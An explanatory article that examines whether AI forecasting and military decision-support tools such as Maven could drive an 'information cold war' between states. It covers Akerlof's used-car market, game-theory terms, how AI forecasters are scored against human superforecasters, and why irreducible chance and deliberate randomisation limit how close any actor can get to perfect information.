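# Information asymmetry and the prospect of an AI-driven information cold war

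## The argument and its terms

Information asymmetry is a situation in which one party to a deal, contest or conflict knows something relevant that another does not. States, firms and intelligence services have always sought this advantage, and some now argue that artificial intelligence will make it matter more. If AI systems can gather and analyse information and forecast events much better than human staffs, rivals may settle into an information cold war, a lasting contest short of open conflict in which each races to know more than the others and to deny them knowledge. Those who make this argument fear that the race would end in war or in one actor holding power over everyone else.

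The underlying advantage predates AI. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy negotiated limits on their battle fleets while a small American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley read the delegates' telegrams. By a US Army account, Yardley's staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. They also broke the Japanese diplomatic code and learned the lowest ratio of warships that Tokyo would accept. According to Nedved (2023), Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were asking for. The final ratio was 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy.

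It is less clear how much the codebreaking mattered. The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, calls the decrypts "of mixed importance", and too many of the office's records have vanished for anyone to check all of Yardley's later claims. Still, it is easy to see how the decrypts could help. A negotiator who does not know the other side's limit has to weigh a better demand against the risk of a refusal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI agents can fail when they deal with one another, treats this trade-off as the essential reason bargaining under asymmetric information goes wrong. The Americans mostly avoided it because they knew Japan's limit and could push for it with little fear that the Japanese would walk out.

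### What the terms mean

The standard example of information asymmetry is the used-car market, which the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. The seller knows whether the car is good, but the buyer does not. Suppose half the cars on offer are good and half are bad. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner; a bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, so only bad cars stay on the market, and once buyers realise this they will pay no more than $4,000. The good cars go unsold, although each sale would have created $2,000 of value for the buyer and seller to share.

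The better-informed side loses here too. An honest owner would gladly prove that the car is sound, but the buyer has no reason to take the owner's word for it. Buyers walk away or pay a mechanic to inspect the car, rather than trying to become as expert as the sellers.

Private information is what an actor knows about its own strength, costs or plans that others cannot directly observe. Japan's fallback position was private information until Yardley's staff read it. In a less clear-cut case, the Soviet Union bought about 9.5 million metric tons of American wheat and 3.7 million of corn in 1972 after poor harvests, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Officials in Washington did not know how much Moscow was buying, so the government kept subsidising the sales, and the prices of some grains more than doubled, as Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting* recounted.

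In 1972 Washington knew at least something about the bad Soviet harvest, but it missed the size of the Soviet grain purchases. A declassified CIA document describes a telegram of 5 July from the American agricultural attaché in Moscow, which put the Soviet grain crop 10 million tons below the previous year's. The US Department of Agriculture used the estimate in an unclassified report nine days later. The difference between the harvest and the purchases matters for AI because better satellites and models can improve a crop estimate, whereas a buying plan may be known to only a few people and kept in locked files.

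Two more terms, which people often confuse, come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Players have complete information when they all know the rules of the game and what each player stands to gain or lose from every outcome. They have perfect information when each player, at every turn, knows all the earlier moves. Chess has both. Rock-paper-scissors has complete but imperfect information, because both players know what beats what but move at the same time. Haggling aloud over a house has perfect but incomplete information, because buyer and seller hear every offer but don't know each other's limit. At Washington, the Americans mainly moved closer to complete information by learning what Japan would accept.

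People debating AI use "perfect information" more loosely, to describe an actor that knows nearly everything relevant to its decision. This is a much stronger condition, because it includes rivals' moves, aims and limits, as well as events such as harvests that no player controls. It also includes the future, which neither technical term covers. Chess players, for example, see the whole board but cannot be sure what their opponent will do next. Theorems about games of perfect information therefore do not apply to a government with very good intelligence.

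A decision-support system is software that collects, analyses or forecasts to inform a decision that a person still makes. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe a military example, the American Maven Smart System, which cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. Civilian versions include AI forecasters, language models that give probabilities for future events, usually with added research tools and instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that forecasting systems could help institutions predict world events and compare the effects of policies. In practice, the person may not really be making the decision. Matei and Reed acknowledge automation bias, people's tendency to overtrust a system that has usually been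 right, and an officer with a minute to approve a recommendation may simply accept it.

Matei and Reed also use "information asymmetry" in their own sense, to mean a deliberate imbalance inside one army, in which detailed data flow up to headquarters and short, selective guidance comes back down. This is a theory of good staff work and has little to do with the gap between opponents.

### The argument in five premises

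The case for expecting an information cold war comes down to this:

1. AI decision support greatly raises what an actor can know and predict.
2. An actor that knows more can exploit those who know less.
3. Rivals must therefore keep up.
4. The race drives the leaders towards near-perfect information.
5. The result is unstable, or it concentrates power.

Much of the material for the first three premises appears in an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, written around 2019. It begins with information overload. American officials took eight years to process the 1880 census, which asked only 26 questions, and for a long time more data tended to mean more confusion. According to the essay, machine learning changes this because the systems work best with vast datasets and improve with feedback, so anyone with enough raw data can make better decisions than competitors. As an earlier example of such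 an advantage, the essay cites the Rothschild banking family, whose agents and couriers gave it exclusive access to financial and political news.

It takes a feedback loop to turn an information advantage into a race. More data let a company build better products, which attract more users, who supply more data. The Belfer Center applies this logic to countries, and can cite leaders who seem to believe it. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has said that "whoever acquires and controls" data will attain hegemony, and Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. China had by then restricted foreign firms' access to data inside the country, and Russia and India introduced laws that require companies to store much of their data domestically.

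This is decent evidence that governments think they are in a race, but weaker evidence that they are right. The commercial loop works because customers keep choosing the product and handing over their data. An intelligence service has no such customers, and when one of its successes becomes known, its targets have good reason to grow more careful.

By 2024 the first and third premises had become policy advice. *Intelligence Innovation* (2024), a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, tied intelligence advantage over China to technological innovation. Its executive summary describes rapidly growing volumes of data, much of it open or for sale. It also describes new AI tools that can draw insight from this data and a private sector that is ahead of governments.

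In 2021, a three-part series on the online forum LessWrong gave an early, detailed account of how better prediction by AI services could affect the risk of war. The series grew out of a ten-week summer project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute. Its last part, *Possible Worlds after Prediction Take-off*, includes a scenario in which a single government has the best prediction services.

The argument depends on some of its five premises more than others. The fourth is the most ambitious, but the argument could do without most of it, since a state that is merely well ahead of its rivals might do plenty of damage. The argument needs the third more, because without it there is an advantage but no race. Like Akerlof's buyers, those who know less can refuse to deal or insist on an inspection instead of trying to catch up. The fifth premise includes two outcomes. Rivals who stay close may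 frighten each other into a war, while a leader who has pulled far ahead is no longer in much of a race, so evidence for one outcome will often count against the other.

*Artificial Intelligence and Asymmetric Information Theory* (2015) made an early case that AI can also shrink information asymmetries. Economists already knew two ways to close an information gap. In signalling, which Michael Spence studied, the informed party does something to show what it knows, as a job applicant does by earning a degree. In screening, which Joseph Stiglitz studied, the less informed party gets the other party to reveal what it knows. The paper claims that social networks running on AI already signal information about people more accurately than the people themselves do, which reduces the need for screening.

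This is plausible for a job applicant with a public profile and much less so for a navy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the good counterargument that bargaining failures of this kind come from strategic incentives to hide information and mislead, which general advances in AI may not remove. Information is a strategic asset, so whoever has an advantage will want to protect it. By contrast, *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI processing tools and open data are making it harder for intelligence services to work in secret, which could leave them as exposed as the people they watch.

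Whether AI widens or narrows an information gap seems to depend on who has the tools and how hard the other side tries to hide information. If two rivals have equally good systems and neither can conceal much, the gap closes. The argument for an information cold war depends on unequal access or successful concealment, and it is strongest where both are present.

### The phrase and its neighbours

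"Information cold war" is a descriptive phrase that appears to have no settled author or definition, and similar wording often refers to something else. For example, The National Interest's *In the Information Battlespace, Cold War II Has Already Begun* is about information warfare by China and Russia.

Information warfare here means spreading propaganda and falsehoods to sway a public or a government. It targets what other people believe, while the contest that the five premises describe is primarily about what an actor knows. The two overlap when falsehoods reach decision-makers, because a forged document or a corrupted dataset can leave a rival's leaders knowing less than they think they do. A campaign to turn voters against each other may do great harm without affecting that contest. Some writers nevertheless treat the two together. Modern Diplomacy's *The Cyber Cold War* (2025) describes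 a single rivalry over algorithms, sensors and data that includes trade restrictions, autonomous weapons and mass disinformation.

The better-established label "AI cold war" refers to the rivalry between the United States and China over the technology itself. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the label to an October 2018 Wired article and reviews 62 academic publications that use it, along with major policy papers. That rivalry is over who leads in AI, who controls the advanced chips and whose military adopts the systems first. A country could win it and still be badly informed about its opponent's plans, while a country with no leading models of its own could be well informed if it bought good ones and used them on excellent sources.

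Criticisms of the older label are still relevant because "cold war" has the same connotations in both phrases. The critics He and Heeks cite object that the label exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves the interests of technology firms and defence contractors, and undermines cooperation on research and regulation. One of their historical examples bears directly on the third premise. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, both of which turned out not to exist. A rival's knowledge is far harder to observe than bombers or missiles, which can be photographed and counted, so governments that try to match it could base years of policy on a guess.

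## What AI already adds to forecasting and intelligence work

The first premise, that AI decision support greatly raises what an actor can know and predict, has more data behind it than the other four, at least for prediction. Forecasts of public events can be scored because the events either happen or don't. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring forecasts by political and economic experts in the 1980s. They did barely better than random guessing, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later found a small group of skilled forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, and AI researchers now use them as the human standard.

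In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, that machines had more or less reached this standard. Results from the following autumn mostly support his claim. But much intelligence work consists of other tasks, such as finding a missile launcher in a satellite image, and the public evidence on those is thinner.

### How an AI forecaster works

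Developers usually build an AI forecaster from an ordinary commercial model such as ChatGPT or Claude. They add a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a long research process. The scaffold provides set prompts, search tools and advice on when to create sub-agents, which are copies of the model with narrower tasks.

Alexander asked a system from the startup FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it launched three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, for $8. A competing system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one reads the question. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check the answer until 2040, and forecasters who read the same public evidence can all make the same mistake.

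An AI forecasting system starts with a precise question, because a vague one such as "will colds become rarer?" has no agreed answer. It breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for material on each, and discards what is old or irrelevant. A model then reads what is left and estimates a probability.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs some deliberately simple AI forecasters, or bots, that use a single prompt. The prompt contains the question, the exact conditions for a "yes", a news summary and the date. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder to lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

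Most of the better systems repeat this several times, often with different models, and combine the answers. Suppose five runs give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 40%. The average is 13.2%, but the median is 7%, so using the median limits the effect of the 40% answer, which may come from misreading the question. Some developers also correct for past errors. If events their system rated 80% likely have happened 90% of the time, they raise its future 80% forecasts.

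Metaculus reviewed eleven of its own analyses in *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis published in May of that year. In its autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the prize winners combined several forecasts. Winners called a model about 28 times per question on average, compared with about 7 times for the others. In one live test that the synthesis cites, removing search made forecasting error about 3.6 times as large. These systems depend heavily on what they can look up, so they may be less reliable on questions about things a government keeps secret.

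### Keeping score

Nobody can grade a single forecast of 7%, because both outcomes are compatible with it. Over many questions, forecasters commonly use the Brier score. Take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, square the result, and average over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters on three invented questions:

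| Question | Result | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | Yes | 70% | 0.0900 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will the two sides sign a ceasefire by June? | No | 20% | 0.0400 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Will the president win re-election? | Yes | 60% | 0.1600 | 30% | 0.4900 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.097** | | **0.165** |

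The bold forecaster came closer on two of the three questions and still lost, because squaring makes one bad miss expensive.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, reports accuracy on an index where higher is better. Harford explains that a perfect forecaster would get 100 and one who always says 50-50 would get 50. The typical superforecaster gets 68.9. So would somebody who gave 68.9% to a list of events that all happened and 31.1% to a list of events that all failed to happen. These values fit a simple formula, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). By that formula the cautious forecaster in the table also gets 68.9, and the bold one 59.4. (ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of its questions as well, which the invented example ignores.)

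The best human forecasters do about as well as someone who says 70%, 20% and 60% when the answers are yes, no and yes. That is far from knowing what will happen, but it is useful, and Harford's figure for ordinary people is only 62.8.

Metaculus uses a different score, based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In its head-to-head comparisons, zero means the two sides did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means one side gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the other side did, for example 61% against 50%.

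### AI against the best human forecasters

Many earlier announcements that AI had caught up with superforecasters came from backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. Metaculus had good reason to distrust backtests in its May synthesis. A search can turn up an article from after the event, and models are poor at disregarding information from their training data. Live tournaments avoid these problems because nobody knows the outcome when the forecasters answer.

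Metaculus has run six live comparisons between a team of top bots and a team of professional forecasters, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest scores on 1 December:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
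| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no visible progress against the professionals for the first year, but then the gap nearly closed. It is hard to say exactly when, because the series has no score for autumn 2025.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), released on 2 September, gives the spring results. The two teams had 99 questions in common. Metaculus calculates that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 points in the bots' favour. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin, much as the cautious forecaster overtook the bold one in the example above. The summer gap was even smaller. If the two teams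 were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

The professionals did better in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten finished above every bot, and in summer four did. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten, so an agency that buys an average AI forecaster is unlikely to get the results in the headlines.

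The May synthesis gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement comes from scaffolds rather than the underlying models. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so 8 points, the middle of that range, is equivalent to about nine months of model progress. This estimate may be a little high because it uses the five best bots, some of which were presumably lucky, but several people in the field told Alexander that it was too low.

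In July, Alexander estimated when the best AI systems would match the top professional forecasters. Metaculus' trend for plain models, moved forward nine months to reflect the best systems' lead, gave those systems a score of about 31, against 36 for the professionals. At a gain of 0.9 points a month, they would catch up in about six months. The team results for spring and summer suggest that the best bots were already closer than that.

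*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that by November ordinary commercial models were only about six months behind the specialised systems. If this is right, anyone with a subscription can match an organisation's excellent private scaffold after roughly half a year. The organisation can keep its lead only by improving its own system as fast as the commercial models improve.

The Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which people and bots answer about fifty questions, shows the same trend with more noise. In the spring 2026 cup, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. During the summer cup, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, ahead of the best human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.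 De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens the cups to exhibition matches. The comparison seems fair, since only two of the ten best humans in spring were in the top ten at Alexander's mid-season check in July, and one of Preseen's own bots had fallen to 40th.

### ForecastBench and the market price

The other main evidence is ForecastBench, which has many more questions but an older human benchmark. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, found that the leading system, from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. By October 2026, the best AI scored 68.8 against the superforecasters' 68.9,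 according to Harford.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within weeks. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that ForecastBench compares this year's machines with forecasts that people made in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and experiments have found that teams do better. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

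This is a good objection to ForecastBench, but it weakens the overall case less than it did in July. Good Judgment could then add that Metaculus' professionals, who forecast the same questions at the same time as the bots, were winning "by a large margin". The spring and summer scores no longer support that claim. ForecastBench's human forecasts are out of date and Metaculus has few questions, so neither is conclusive alone, but they have different weaknesses and their results now agree.

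Good Judgment's other objection matters more for information asymmetry. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. The test shows the AI systems this price. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw, which is close to copying them.

Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had improved on the market price. As of 11 August, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price. None had beaten it after Dominus allowed for the few among 527 that would look good by luck. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came close but also failed this test.

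An AI system that reproduces a public market price may be accurate, but it gives its owner no advantage over a rival who looks up the price. The gain is larger on questions that no market covers, which include most of the questions a foreign ministry or a company has.

Founders report profits from prediction markets that seem at odds with Dominus' result. One told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months. Another reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, and their accounts can be consistent with Dominus' result. ForecastBench scores a system on every question it gets, while a trader bets only where the price looks wrong, and an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for such prices.

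These are only a few successes, reported by the bots' owners at an industry conference where people whose bots lost money had less reason to speak up. The first founder also told Alexander that the trick would not work again on the same scale, because the easy money on Kalshi was gone and others had entered the market with similar AIs.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI for a time put it below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but the Brier scores for a single event like this differ by about 0.01, and a forecaster who says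 100% and is wrong takes the maximum penalty. It would take many more such decisions to show that people can sense when the market is wrong and the AI can't.

Where an institution has good data and a regular schedule, AI so far seems to usually match the experts. A machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank forecast quarterly economic growth with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).

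### The questions that leaders ask

If AI forecasters only match the best people, their main advantages are lower price and greater volume. Alexander estimates that hiring human superforecasters for a question like the one about colds would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $8 a question, a ministry could ask 1,000 questions a day for $8,000, and repeat them whenever the news changed. Governments have long been able to get forecasts of this quality, but only on a handful of big issues.

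Tournament questions, however, typically have a clear answer within months and plenty of public material bearing on them. Metaculus, for example, asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. But someone with a decision to make usually wants to know what will happen *if* they do one thing rather than another.

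AI is, or recently was, weaker on these conditional questions. Alexander wrote in November that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested models on them about a year earlier, and that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved since then but still trailed top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new benchmark.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a system predicts that war is likely if the government moves troops to the border. Governments tend to move troops when war is already likely, so the forecast may be accurate without showing whether moving them makes war more probable. A leader needs to know that effect, but ordinary forecasting tournaments can't score predictions of it, because no one can observe what would have happened under a different decision. The institute's researchers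 are trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change exactly one decision and see what follows. Results from a game may not apply well to real crises, but it is hard to think of another way to check causal predictions.

Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. Anyone who expects AI to change the balance of power between states would want good forecasts of AI progress.

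Some of the value of forecasting may also come from the process itself. Harford points out that a good planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think through what might happen, and that asking a machine for a number skips this. Tetlock and colleagues have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. An official who gets a probability from an AI in five minutes may be no better prepared for the less likely outcome.

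### Maven, from sensor to target

Military decision support mostly deals with the present: where things are, what they are, and what to do about them. The best-known system is Maven. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, and Google, its first contractor, withdrew the next year after its employees protested. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, reports a five-year army contract worth $480 million from 2024. The software company Palantir makes the current product, the Maven Smart System.

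The system puts data from satellites, drones, radar and other sensors on a shared map. Image-recognition models scan the pictures and mark objects that look like, for example, a rocket launcher. The software places each detection next to whatever else the headquarters has about that location, such as intercepted signals or reports from other units. An analyst looks at the combined record and either dismisses the detection or proposes the object as a target. The software can then suggest which aircraft or guns could reach the target, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.

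Much of AI's appeal is that it can combine sources. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, told an AFCEA conference in 2026 that AI applied to only one system does not give the whole picture. But a single important entry that is out of date can make the combined record unreliable. If a database still lists a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left, the software can recognise the building correctly and still help to propose the wrong target.

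American regional commands around the world were using Palantir's Maven AI heavily by the spring of 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO completed its own purchase on 25 March 2025. The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform* reports that the alliance wanted it for intelligence fusion, targeting, situational awareness, planning and faster decisions.

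A year later, in March 2026, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a NATO headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, told the defence publisher Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", referring to what the alliance had bought.

NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. The alliance's military headquarters announced this in a press release on 30 June (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*), though some writers date the announcement to 12 August, when NATO (2026) published an account of it. The system had met all the requirements of NATO's operational command and had clearance to run on the alliance's classified network. It can work with different AI models, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta.

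NATO tested Maven in several exercises over the preceding year. In one, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, it automated parts of the exercise script and the opposing force's responses. About 550 people used Maven at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

All this shows that a large alliance has built Maven into its headquarters and trusts it with secret data, but it is little evidence of whether commanders make better decisions with it. NATO's account gives no error rates and no comparison with a staff working without Maven, and "full technical operational capability" means that the software does what the buyer specified.

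### Speed, volume and judgement

There is little doubt that Maven saves time on satellite images, as Matei and Reed reported, because an army can time the work. Accuracy is harder to measure, and unless it improves too, faster work produces more mistakes. Suppose a headquarters reviews 50 possible targets a day and 10% are mistakes, which leaves officers five bad proposals to catch. If software raises the number of proposals to 1,000 and the error rate stays the same, there are 100 bad ones, and spending one minute checking each of the 1,000 takes almost 17 hours. The error rate would have to fall to 0.5% to get back to five bad proposals a day.

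Forecasting has the same problem in a milder form. If a ministry asks 1,000 questions a day, its staff cannot read 1,000 rationales with 200 sources each, so in practice it will either trust most of the answers or ignore them.

This raises the question of what an intelligence service can delegate to AI. William Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst who writes for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, starts *AI and Expertise* from the idea that intelligence is already a form of delegation, in which decision-makers delegate "their senses and sense-making" to a service. The service recruits someone who can sit in on another government's deliberations when a policymaker can't, or photographs an enemy's missiles for a military planner who can't go and look at them. Analysts then work out what the material means.

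In Martin's terms, the forecasting results are almost entirely about sense-making, and they come from questions on which the important information is public. Maven also does some sensing, because it finds things in images that no analyst would have had time to examine. Neither the forecasting models nor Maven can provide a source inside a foreign cabinet meeting, and neither would have uncovered the Soviet grain-buying plan of 1972. A service that relies on AI also delegates a second time, from the analyst to the model, and the policymaker may not know which parts of an assessment a person has checked.

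People disagree about how much human judgement should count once AI makes analysis easy. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, argues in Military Strategy Magazine that it will count for more. When anyone can produce a sophisticated assessment, having one no longer sets a strategist apart, and the scarce skill is deciding what to aim for and whether the means fit the aim. De Neufville has moved towards the opposite view, at least on forecasting, reasoning that people often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, and an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For one cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents.

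On questions with a clear answer, the 2026 results favour de Neufville's view, even allowing for the connection to Preseen. They don't address Smith's concern, because a government can't use a Brier score to decide what it should want. AI forecasts also may not keep improving once they surpass the best human forecasters, and some researchers predict that they can't become much better than those forecasters.

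Better forecasts also have to persuade the people who use them. Alexander asked the two commercial systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty that slows down AI and verifies compliance at data centres. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's own movement had put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and Alexander did not give up on the treaty, reasoning that the question was too unusual for the systems to handle well. Alexander may be right, since the tournaments contain few questions of this kind, but a head of government could give the same reason for dismissing any unwelcome forecast.

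## How close to perfect information a competitor can get

The fourth premise, that the race drives its leaders towards near-perfect information, requires AI to do much more than match good human forecasters. Harford describes the superforecasters' score, which the best AI systems have nearly reached, as "a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience". Better AI should close some of the remaining gap, but it can't close the rest, because some of what a competitor wants to know is random or hasn't been decided yet.

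### The part that is luck

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% will still average a Brier score of 0.21 on events of this kind, because three in ten of them don't happen. This is irreducible error, which remains even when a forecaster does everything right. A weaker forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22, so near the best possible score, even a clear difference in skill barely changes the result.

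The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think people are already near that ceiling. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that forecasts of geopolitical events have high irreducible error. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at making them, especially teams of humans with simple automated tools. They concede that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their prediction applies to events such as elections and has little bearing on how well a machine can locate artillery.

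Metaculus' best bots are level with a team of professionals. Kapoor and Narayanan expect progress to stop at about this level, but a system on its way to much higher scores would also pass through it, so the results so far don't settle whether they are right. An AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), though luck matters a lot in the cups. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes its predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be, but it is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified.

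Daniel Reeves also expects a low ceiling. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, in Reeves's newsletter AGI Friday, compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. In 2010 Reeves and colleagues tested prediction markets on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found that they did only slightly better than very simple statistical models. Reeves therefore expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting, even if it becomes wildly superhuman at most other things. This prediction covers the next couple of years, and Reeves allows that it may not hold for a true superintelligence.

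Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a bad guide, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches close. The sports markets beat constant 50% forecasts by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus' professionals beat them by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. A well-calibrated forecaster would get the sports score if every match were a 70–30 call, and the geopolitical score if every question were about 86–14. Reeves and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection by checking lopsided football games separately. Even there, the best market's typical error was 13.0 points, against 13.5 for a model that used only the two teams' win-loss records and which team was at home. This answers the objection reasonably well for football, but doesn't explain why geopolitics looks so much more predictable.

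Alexander then estimated how much better AI could get, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Each estimate assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it. The last column applies to a hypothetical market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen.

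| Assumed size of AI's lead over top humans | Highest AI score | AI's average forecast for the event |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The lead of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines' lead over human champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander calls these analogies rough, and the chess one seems the weakest because chess has no luck and no hidden information. But Alexander is on the optimistic side of this debate and puts a 70% chance on AI going far beyond top humans. Even under the highest of these estimates, AI would assign only a 62% probability to an event that is about to happen.

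The ceiling also depends on what information the forecaster has. A coup planned for Thursday may look like a 2% event to someone reading the newspapers and nearly certain to the plotters. A smarter model that reads the same newspapers may not get far above 2%, but a model with access to the plotters' conversations could. Part of what looks like chance in a public forecasting tournament is someone else's private information, so a competitor with excellent sources could beat these estimates on some questions.

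### A defender with a coin

An opponent can also create chance on purpose. Suppose an attacker can take the north road or the south road, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The attacker gets through by choosing the unguarded road. The attacker's AI has a copy of every order the defender ever gave and an excellent model of the defender's personality.

The defender tosses a coin each night and guards the north road on heads. Now the AI's advice is worthless, because whichever road it recommends is unguarded half the time. To see this in general, let *p* be the chance that the defender guards the north and *q* the chance that the attacker goes south. The attacker's chance of getting through is

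*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

When *p* is 0.5, the attacker's chance of getting through is 0.5 for every value of *q*. If the defender guards the north on 60% of nights, that chance becomes 0.4 + 0.2*q*. The attacker then does best by always going south, which succeeds 60% of the time.

A good AI is useful for spotting such slips, but it needs data. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses only about 3% of the time, so the attacker should watch for about a hundred nights before relying on the pattern. An AI can also exploit subtler habits. People who try to act randomly tend to alternate too much, so a defender might guard each road exactly half the time but switch roads on 60% of nights. An AI that always bets on a switch then gets its owner through 60% of the time as well. The defender can fix this by going back to the coin, with no downside.

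Even high accuracy may be useless against a defender who randomizes well. Suppose an attack that gets through in the north does twice as much damage as one that gets through in the south. The defender's best plan is to guard the north on two nights out of three, chosen at random. An AI that predicts "north" every night is right 67% of the time, but its owner gains nothing. Attacking in the north succeeds a third of the time for double damage, and attacking in the south succeeds two-thirds of the time for single damage, so the average damage is the same.

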